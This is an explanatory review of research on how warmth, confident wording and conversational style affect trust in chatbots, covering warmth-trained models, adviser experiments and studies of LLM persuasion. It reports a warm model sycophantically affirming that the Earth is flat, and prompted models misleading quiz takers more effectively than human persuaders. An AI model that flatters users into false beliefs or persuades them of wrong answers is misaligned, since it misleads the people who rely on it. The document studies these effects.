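Developers also choose how friendly a model sounds, and making it friendlier can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from conversations that users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its meaning. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then compared each warm model with its original on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

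Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down suggested that the Earth was flat. The warm model sympathised and replied, "You're right, the Earth is flat!", while the original model corrected the mistake.

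To check that warmth caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. So most of them had probably kept their knowledge but used it less in conversation. A reluctance to contradict the user would explain part of this, but not why errors on plain trivia questions rose by 4.9 points.

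Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors, but not how certain the wording was or how confident the answers seemed to readers. If readers trusted a warm model's answers as much as the original's, the 7.4-point rise in errors would add 7.4 points to their overconfidence. But not all of the bad answers sounded sure, as examples in a summary with the same title show (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). A warm model's answer to whether coughing can stop a heart attack included the phrase "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Another's answer to whether Hitler escaped to Argentina included a proposal to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together".

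Companies can also set a model's tone without retraining it by using a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational this way in January 2026, and it also lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and use of emojis. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt, accuracy also fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest, 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, occurred when the user had stated a wrong belief.

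### False health advice in a conversational style

Tone can also affect how much people believe a false claim. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Those who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that this was true even of blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

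Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style makes people less likely to think of the chatbot this way, so they trust it more.

The experiment also tested a tool for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some people had to click a button to run the check before they could continue, some could choose whether to click, some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and the rest saw no button or warning. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the results from people who had to click are a fairer test of the tool. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether checking helps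 people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them more suspicious.

The icon works like a hedge on every answer, since it looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. It did not lower trust, even though each person saw only one answer and had no time to get used to it.

### When warmth and tailoring persuade less

A friendlier tone doesn't always make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to decide on a budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Participants read the experts' assessment, approved or rejected the budget the experts recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

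The assistant used the same prepared arguments with every participant. The warm version added greetings, praise such as "Great question", and emojis. The tailored version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain version was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by 7.2 points, and tailoring alone by 7.1. If those effects had added up, the warm and tailored version would have been about 14 points less persuasive than the plain one, but the difference was only 3.6 points, small enough to be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's job seem natural from a warm assistant but odd from a neutral one.

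Yazan and colleagues also suggest that praise and tailoring may have made the persuasion attempt more obvious, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer and included analogies that added no information about the budget. Once the researchers controlled for length and readability, neither warmth nor tailoring had a significant effect on its own. The sample was also rather small. It gave an 80% chance of detecting effects about a third larger than the ones they found, so the 7-point estimates may well be too high.

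The style hardly affected people's decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The design doesn't really support that, because the assistant spoke last and the experts couldn't reply.

In a different task, the same researchers found that people agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot suggested the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three.

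The difference may arise because people rely more on tone when they are unsure of a fact and want to get it right. The flood task had no right answer, and participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly.

In the quiz, people could use search engines and other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked every answer, and others never checked. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

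## How readers judge a model's confidence, and whether experience corrects them

A reader who can't check a chatbot's answer has to judge it by other signs, such as how easily it reads, how sure the chatbot seems, and whether its earlier answers were right. Psychologists studied how people judge each other by such signs long before chatbots existed. The habits they found work reasonably well between people, because a speaker's manner usually has some connection with what the speaker knows.

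### Easy reading and sure speakers

A statement seems truer when it is easy to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read and some in colours that were harder to read. People judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true more often. They apparently took the feeling of ease, called processing fluency, as a sign of truth.

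A statement is also easier to take in when the reader has seen it before. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* that people rated false statements as truer on a second reading, including some that contradicted facts they knew, such as the statement that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots.

This habit makes some sense, since people tend to come across true statements more often than any particular false one. It is less useful with language models, whose text reads smoothly whether or not it is true. These experiments varied colour and repetition rather than the quality of the prose, so they show that ease can affect judgements of truth but don't measure how much a chatbot's polished prose does.

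People also assume that someone who sounds sure knows more, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested it in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. Pairs of people discussed a face or a shape and then tried to identify it, and both earned money if they got it right. Only one partner in each pair had good information. That person tended to be more confident and to win the other over, so following the more confident partner was a good strategy. It worked about as well over a computer link as face to face, which suggests that words alone conveyed the confidence. The better-informed partner also typically suggested an answer first, and this may have been the main cue. A chatbot nearly always suggests an answer first, because the user has asked for one.

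The strategy worked because the partners' confidence came from their evidence and neither had any reason to mislead the other. Models' confidence is much less closely related to their accuracy, and readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments overestimated how accurate models were.

People can be swayed by how certain others sound, even without seeing their arguments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people judged personal disputes from Reddit. Some then saw what share of the commenters on each side had sounded certain, but not what the commenters had said. They changed their verdict or became less sure of it 10.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% in a control group. They did so more often when a larger share of the commenters who disagreed with them had sounded certain. Among people who also saw how many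 commenters were on each side, the other side's certainty no longer had a clear effect, so it may matter most when people have little other information.

### The cost of a confident mistake

Confidence can also count against a speaker who turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses who were found to have made a mistake. A witness who had been confident about the mistake lost more credibility than one who had been unsure, and could end up seeming the less credible witness. In a follow-up, *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know (and What You Don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. People preferred the witness who seemed well calibrated, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

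Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their imaginary AI agent, Marvin, whose confident errors hurt people's later decisions more than its hedged right answers did. Marvin's users learned the result after every round, and in a trial the opposing lawyer tries to expose a witness's mistakes, but someone who asks a chatbot about a bridge has neither kind of help.

*Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested how information about advisers' past accuracy changes the effect of their confidence. When people could see how accurate their advisers had been, confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see a confident adviser's record, which made that adviser's mistakes less likely to come to light.

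Chatbot errors are especially likely to go unnoticed. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard for them to spot. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice. Some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

### People expect machines to be sure

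People can judge a machine to be more confident than a person even when the two behave alike and there is no text to judge from. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments and published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In the first, people watched another participant and a robot judge which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the participant or robot had been, from 0 to 100. The same statistical model of a real person's behaviour generated the choices and response times for both. The average rating was 54 for the robot and 46 for the person.

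The gap was 12 points when both behaved in a fast, uniform, machine-like way. It was 9 points when the researchers removed the pictures and called the robot a "computer algorithm", and 4 points when the task was to say which of two countries had more people. In another experiment, people made their own choice before seeing an adviser's. They reversed 30% of the choices that the advice contradicted, and did so more often if they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

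Viewers took quick answers as a sign of confidence, and response time affected their ratings of the robot about a quarter more than their ratings of the person. People tend to answer faster when they are sure, so speed is a sensible cue to their confidence, but it is a poor cue with chatbots because a standard language model writes guesses as quickly as facts.

Colombatto and Fleming attribute the gap partly to beliefs about ability, which they tested in their last experiment. People watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw after each choice whether it was correct. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, and people no longer got feedback. On average, people rated the confidence of the formerly better algorithm at 59 and the other at 55.

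Beliefs about ability therefore affect perceived confidence, but they may not explain the whole gap between machines and people. A 25-point difference in accuracy changed confidence ratings by only 4 points, while the gap between the robot's ratings and the person's was two or three times that size. Perhaps people believe that machines are far better at finding faint patterns. Colombatto and Fleming suspect that people also generally tend to see AI as confident, whatever the task.

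In the sixth experiment, people watched a human and an algorithm name the emotion on a face, a task people may expect machines to be bad at. There was no overall difference between the ratings of the two. People who watched the algorithm first rated the human higher (73 to 69), and people who watched the human first rated the algorithm higher (71 to 67). Colombatto and Fleming think that seeing human mistakes improved people's opinion of the algorithm. Another explanation is that ratings rose as people watched more choices, which favoured whichever they watched second.

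In the experiments where a robot or algorithm had a lead, that lead was largest at the start and shrank as people watched, though it lasted to the end in the first experiment. None of the agents wrote text, so the results don't show how these expectations combine with a chatbot's confident wording.

### Four conversations with a good or bad adviser

The experiments in Jones and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, not day 5.)

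Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", in chats that typically took about a minute. In the first three experiments the adviser was always OpenAI's GPT-4.5, privately instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first four chats it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant in two of those chats and disagreed in the other two, so an adviser that was always wrong did not stand out by disagreeing more often. In the fifth chat it always disagreed, and the table shows how often it won the participant over.

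| Experiment and final question | Correct answers shown after each chat? | Always-right adviser | Half-right adviser | Always-wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: one the participant was sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: one the participant was sure of and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
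| 4: one the participant was sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People who got feedback followed the bad adviser much less than the good one, but the adviser's record didn't detectably affect how much people followed the advice when they got no feedback. These first two experiments took place at different times with different students, so the third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The result was the same.

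The adviser also had a harder task in the third experiment, because it argued for the wrong answer to participants who began with an average confidence of 95% in the right one. Even so, 48% of those who had no feedback gave up the right answer to an adviser that had been wrong in every earlier chat. An adviser that had been right in every earlier chat persuaded 38%, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers.

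Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first claim is well supported, since models won most disagreements from the first chat, but the second is less certain. In the third experiment, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 38% of people without feedback and 67% with it, so seeing that record seems to have made people more willing to follow mistaken advice. In the fourth, the planned comparison found no significant rise in trust, but it was unfair because the adviser had argued for the truth more often in the first chats than in the last. Jones and colleagues later added a fairer comparison, which showed a rise from 74% to 90% for a model with a perfect record.

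Following that adviser was reasonable, because participants' own confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Someone who knows this about themselves has good reason to defer to an adviser who has just been right four times out of four. Deferring to the always-wrong adviser was a mistake, but without feedback people had little way of knowing which adviser they had.

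A bare hint was much less persuasive than a conversation. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who saw only "The correct answer is:" followed by an answer adopted the wrong answer in the last round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The adviser's record mattered for hints too. With feedback, 25% followed the always-right source and 6% followed the always-wrong one, so people could learn whom to believe without building any rapport.

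### The same record from a person

The fourth experiment used online participants instead of students and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. Everyone got feedback. Participants weren't told whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Across all five chats, 83% of participants' final answers matched the one GPT-5 argued for, compared with 65% for human advisers. In first chats where the participant and adviser disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%.

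A perfect record raised GPT-5's success in the last chat from 55% to 90%. It hardly helped people, who won 51% of the time with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often explained even right answers badly. This seems plausible, since people made false statements in 35% of the chats where they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One person supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 could explain a right answer well before feedback confirmed it, so each success probably did more for its reputation.

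### Doubt without caution

People often noticed problems with the adviser but did not act on them. In the first experiment, those who had seen the always-wrong adviser's mistakes rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% followed it in the last chat. In the second, which had no feedback, people correctly thought that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the other two, but they followed all three about equally.

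In the third experiment, people who got no feedback also resisted false claims better than true ones during the first four chats. The adviser won 48% of disagreements when it was wrong and 81% when it was right. Yet people who had rejected several of its bad arguments didn't trust it less the next time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

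University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a similar failure in a study of advisers of varying quality. People had trouble applying what they knew about a source in general to individual decisions. They might accept that an adviser usually knew more than they did, but think that this case was an exception. The study also found that people put too much weight on their own judgement, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants gave way easily. In both studies, knowing how good an adviser was did not reliably change what people did with the advice.

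Knowledge of the subject gave people some protection against false claims. Jones and colleagues pooled the chats in which the adviser's record could not have influenced the result. When people were 50% confident in their own answer, models were about equally persuasive for true and false claims. When people were 90% confident, models were about 17 percentage points less successful with a false claim than with a true one. People tend to consult chatbots when they are unsure, which is when this protection is weakest.

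Enjoying effortful thinking predicted resistance, but self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not. Participants also couldn't tell an honest mistake from deception. After four of the adviser's errors had been exposed, they thought it about equally likely that the adviser was misinformed and that someone had told it to mislead them.

The participants were not paid for right answers and had only five short chats in one sitting. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, compliance with Claude declined over a longer series. Jones and colleagues' advisers also argued for false answers on purpose, while a chatbot in ordinary use usually errs by accident. The experiments did not vary how sure the adviser sounded, so they can't show whether a confident chatbot loses more trust than a cautious one when people discover a mistake.

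### Adopting the answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it *cognitive surrender* when someone adopts an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces their own reasoning. They distinguish this from using a calculator for one step of a problem, where the person is still in charge of the rest.

The experiment used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 seems right. Participants in the AI group could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

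In the first study, with 359 people, participants with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

Accuracy is a better measure. People solved 46% of the puzzles without the assistant, 71% when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. The 14-point drop when it was wrong includes puzzles on which people never consulted it. If accuracy on those puzzles didn't change, consulting a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by about 27 points.

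The assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where the assistant was right and cases where it was wrong, rose only from 46% to 51%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 19 points to 26. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

Haste does not seem to be the main reason. In a second study, people with a 30-second limit followed 72% of the wrong answers they consulted, and people with no limit followed 75%. But the studies did not measure how hard people thought, so someone who worked through the assistant's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, and GPT-4o's usual record on well-known puzzles may have given people some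 reason to trust it.

In the third study, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave conclude that money and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but do not eliminate it.

The accuracy figures are less encouraging, because wrong advice did at least as much harm in the group with money and feedback as in the control group. On the one puzzle each person did without the assistant, accuracy was 42% in the control group and 64% in the group with money and feedback, so people evidently tried harder. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy was 31% and 46%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and 19 in the other, compared with what people could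 do alone. This may be partly because the assistant was right or wrong at random, so feedback could teach people that it was unreliable but not which of its answers to reject.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer, unlike Shaw and Nave's participants. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline, whether they asked for the advice or it appeared unprompted.

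The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a study in which people answered questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, with or without advice from a model called Step 3.5 Flash. People said "I don't know" 44% of the time without the advice and 3% of the time with it. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9% with the advice, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

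If the accuracy figures cover all the questions, including those people declined to answer, wrong answers rose from 29% when people worked alone to 88% with AI. Under a rule that gives a point for each correct answer and takes one off for each error, they would have scored −2 per hundred questions alone and −79 with AI. Their confidence was within 3 percentage points of their accuracy when they worked alone, but 67 points too high with AI.

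Paying people for accuracy raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 3% to 8% and accuracy from 9% to 16%, but both remained far below their levels without AI.

Accuracy fell largely because the researchers picked questions the model usually got wrong. They did this to rule out the explanation that participants were sensibly relying on a good tool. But that reasoning works only if participants could tell the tool was bad. Someone who has had mostly good answers from chatbots may reasonably expect another one, and so has no need to say "I don't know". Confidence of 76% about the colour of a football shirt is harder to justify, because participants had no way to check the model's answer.

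The finding about unsolicited advice matters outside the laboratory. Google Search, for example, now shows AI-written summaries to people who may only have wanted a list of links.

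## Whether confident wording explains the persuasive advantage

If people take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a model that always sounds confident should win arguments it doesn't deserve to win. The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from the quiz experiment in which Claude put Darwin on HMS Endeavour. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, May 2025), reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had out-persuaded people. The revised version by Liu and colleagues adds a second model to the experiments and the words "and Why" to the title. Its abstract suggests that the models' advantage may come from "expressing higher conviction than humans".

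### A quiz with money on both sides

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States and made 354 of them persuaders. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were true-or-false trivia, such as the question about Darwin's ship. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as Neil Armstrong and "Lassie Armstrong" for the first person on the Moon. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, so nobody could look up the answers.

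For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders and Claude both saw the correct answer, or the recent trend if the question was a forecast. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They spent two to three minutes on each question.

Every participant earned £5. The 50 most effective persuaders earned another £10, and so did the 50 most accurate of the quiz takers who had a partner. These bonuses partly address the common complaint that the humans in such comparisons have no reason to make an effort. But a one-in-seven chance of £10 is a modest incentive, and the persuaders were ordinary online participants with no particular skill in arguing.

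The table shows compliance, which is how often quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for.

| | Claude | Human persuaders | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |

Claude's lead was about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers got right, where a persuader could add little because nearly everyone already knew the answer. Claude's lead for right answers shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while its lead for wrong answers was still 9.7 points. The evidence that Claude is better than people at misleading is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better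 at informing.

Correct advice from Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy 12 points above the solo group's 70%, and wrong advice lowered it by 15 points. Human persuaders moved it by 8 points in either direction. Since right and wrong advice were equally common, people with a persuader were about as accurate overall as people without one. But their average confidence was higher, at 75.3% with a human persuader and 78.9% with Claude, compared with 66.5% in the solo group. People who talked to Claude were right about 69% of the time, so their confidence was about 10 points too high, while the solo group's was about 4 points too low.

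### A second model with a smaller advantage

In a follow-up study, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek-V3 as their partner and 185 took it alone. Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first study, using only the two kinds of question that appeared in both studies.

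| Compliance on shared questions | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.6% | 67.2% | 59.3% |
| Arguing for the right answer | 91.9% | 94.0% | 89.8% |
| Arguing for the wrong answer | 34.7% | 40.0% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek's lead over people was statistically significant only for wrong answers. Human persuaders already got 90% compliance for right answers on these questions, which left DeepSeek little room to do better. This comparison is also weaker than the one between Claude and people, because DeepSeek's quiz takers came from a different group at a different time.

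### The advantage shrinks during the quiz

Human persuaders' compliance rate did not change over the course of the questions. Claude's rate started about 13 points above theirs and fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth question. DeepSeek's rate started 7 points above theirs and fell by 0.8 points per question, so it ended roughly level with the human rate.

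Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers' compliance with Claude on those fell by 1.6 points per question, while the decline on the others was small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance was 72.6% before such an episode and 60.5% after it. Knowledgeable quiz takers would have such episodes earlier and more often, which could produce a drop by itself. But in the same comparison for human persuaders, compliance barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%, so people seem to have trusted Claude less after noticing it was wrong.

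This looks inconsistent with *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where people kept following a bad adviser unless someone told them the right answers. Liu and colleagues also withheld the answers until the end, but their questions were easier, which probably explains the difference. People working alone got 70% of them right, compared with 49% in the other study's first experiment, so Liu's participants had more chances to notice a false claim themselves.

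Quiz takers may also have tired of the models' style. Another Claude model read the transcripts and counted an average of 5.3 repetitive phrasing habits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 3.1 for people. But Claude wrote about five times as many words, so any habit had more chances to appear. Knowing that the partner was an AI probably wasn't enough to cause the decline, because about half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and their compliance with wrong advice didn't decline significantly.

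### How mediation analysis works

Liu and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to find out why Claude did better. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose a school randomly assigns some students to a later start, and they sleep an hour longer and score 6 points higher on tests. If each extra hour of sleep goes with 2 more points among students who start at the same time, then sleep accounts for an estimated 1 × 2 = 2 of the 6 points.

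If the late starters slept no longer than the others, or if sleep had no relation to scores, the estimate would be zero. The school randomised only the start time, not how long students slept. Perhaps calmer students both sleep longer and do better in tests. In that case, calmness would explain the 2 points, and giving everyone an extra hour of sleep would not raise scores.

In the quiz, the persuader corresponds to the start time and wording to sleep. The quiz randomised who talked to Claude, but not Claude's wording, such as how often it wrote "absolutely". Liu and colleagues tested five features, first separately and then together. These are the results for each feature alone.

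| Feature of the persuader's messages | Claude minus people | Compliance points per extra unit | Points of Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximisers per 100 words | +0.15 | +10.4 | 1.5 |
| Boosters per 100 words | −0.46 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hedges per 100 words | −0.60 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Total words in the quiz | +622 | +0.011 | 6.5 |
| Positive emotional tone | −0.02 | +9.2 | −0.2 |

The first two columns multiply to give the third, apart from rounding. Claude's lead is 8.8 points in most of these models, and Liu and colleagues get the same figure when they score the forecasting questions by a different method. Maximisers account for about a sixth of that lead. Claude used more of them than people did, and quiz takers complied more when their persuader used more. In the model with all five features, maximisers still accounted for 1.4 points and were the only feature with a statistically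 significant contribution.

Neither emotional tone nor hedging explains Claude's persuasive advantage. Quiz takers complied more often when messages were more cheerful, but Claude's messages were no more cheerful than people's. Claude hedged less than people did, but quiz takers were no more likely to comply when their persuaders hedged less.

Length has by far the largest estimate, but also the least certain. When all five features were in the model, the estimate fell to 4.8 points, with a plausible range of −1.4 to 10.9. Claude averaged 70 words per question and people averaged 14. With so little overlap in length, the data can hardly separate the effect of a long message from the effects of other differences between Claude and people.

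### What "models persuade because they hedge less" leaves out

In their results section, Liu and colleagues report that hedging explained none of the persuasive advantage, and they call for caution about the maximiser finding. Other parts of the paper, however, encourage the view that models persuade by hedging less. In the discussion, they list the lower rate of hedging among the signs of conviction that may explain Claude's success. In their statement of the study's significance, they go further and write that models succeed by "leveraging a highly confident and sophisticated linguistic style".

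Claude hedged less than the human persuaders only when hedging is measured per 100 words. People used hedging words about 40% more often than the models by that measure, but Claude wrote about five times as much, so a quiz taker would have seen roughly three and a half times as many hedging words from Claude as from a human persuader. Claude's prompt also told it to leave out disclaimers, so it may usually hedge more.

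The hedging result is also weak evidence that hedges don't matter, because the word list measures them badly. It includes "about", "around", "should" and "would", but not "I think", "I believe" or "I'm not sure". The "about" in Claude's false explanation that "darwin wrote about beagles" therefore counted as a hedge. The booster list has a similar problem with "so", "right" and "well". Errors like these tend to hide a real relation between wording and compliance.

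The maximiser list is shorter and cleaner, with eight words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally", but the difference found with it is tiny. At Claude's average length, an extra 0.15 maximisers per 100 words comes to about one more in the whole ten-question quiz. If that word caused the 1.5-point rise in compliance, one extra "absolutely" would change one answer for about every seven people, which is a large effect for a single word. It seems likelier that maximisers occur alongside something else that persuades people, which Liu and colleagues also consider possible.

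Agreement may explain why confident wording and persuasion occur together, since persuaders react to what the other person writes and may become more emphatic once they have won. In one of the published chats, DeepSeek argued that Darwin's ship wasn't the Beagle, and the quiz taker replied, "I also think it's false". DeepSeek wrote that the familiar story was "totally made up" only after that reply, so the maximiser "totally" can't have caused the first sign of agreement.

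The truth of the answer is another possible confounder. By chance, some quiz takers got more questions with truthful advice than others, and each extra one raised their expected compliance with Claude by about 4 points. If Claude uses maximisers such as "absolutely" more often when it is defending the truth, quiz takers who saw more of them would comply more even if the words had no effect. The mediation models, as Liu and colleagues describe them, don't adjust for whether the advice was truthful.

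Flattery is a third possible explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that it was the strategy most closely associated with success. This is also only a correlation, and flattery can overlap with confident wording. For example, "you're absolutely right" flatters the user and contains the maximiser "absolutely".

DeepSeek's results also show that confident wording can't explain why one model persuades more than another. DeepSeek used maximisers more often than Claude did, but it was less persuasive on the questions they shared. In the mediation analysis, DeepSeek's maximisers accounted for a gain of 1.6 points over people and its boosters for a gain of 1.0. Its confident wording may therefore have helped, but something else in its messages apparently roughly cancelled out this gain.

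The sample chats suggest that human persuaders sounded quite sure of their answers but had less to say about them than Claude did, a difference the word counts don't capture. When a quiz taker asked one persuader how confident they were that New Zealand was the right answer, the persuader replied, "very". Another, asked about Edvard Munch, wrote "I know him well and he painted The Scream", and then admitted to not knowing the other painting. Claude described the distorted face and orange sky in The Scream and said that it had sold for about 120 million.

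### Human advisers who sounded more confident

The clearest counterexample is an experiment on investment advice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants chose between two index funds with different fees. For any given investment, one fund paid out more whatever the market did, but it took some arithmetic to see which. Participants got advice from either a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or a person who earned a commission. The fund each adviser promoted was chosen at random.

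Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 24 points when it promoted that fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers also shifted choices in both directions, but by less. A chatbot presented as the investor's bank shifted choices by 10 points more than human advisers did when promoting the better fund, and by 14 points more when promoting the worse one.

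Greubel and colleagues scored the chats with standard text-analysis software that measures confident, status-oriented language. Human advisers scored higher on this measure than the chatbot but were less persuasive. The chatbot's lead in persuasion stayed at 12 to 14 points when the researchers accounted for this measure and five other features of the text, so the features explained none of it. The measure mixes certainty with social status, so it is a rough guide to how sure the advisers sounded. But if confident wording were the main reason models persuade, the chatbot should have scored higher than the human advisers.

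GPT-5 mini's rating of each transcript's persuasiveness did account for most of the chatbot's lead. On a scale from 1 to 9, the chatbot's advice averaged 6.2 and the human advice 4.7. Controlling for this rating reduced the lead from 12 points to 2. But this explanation is rather circular, since it amounts to saying that the advice persuaded people because it was persuasive. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, although ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

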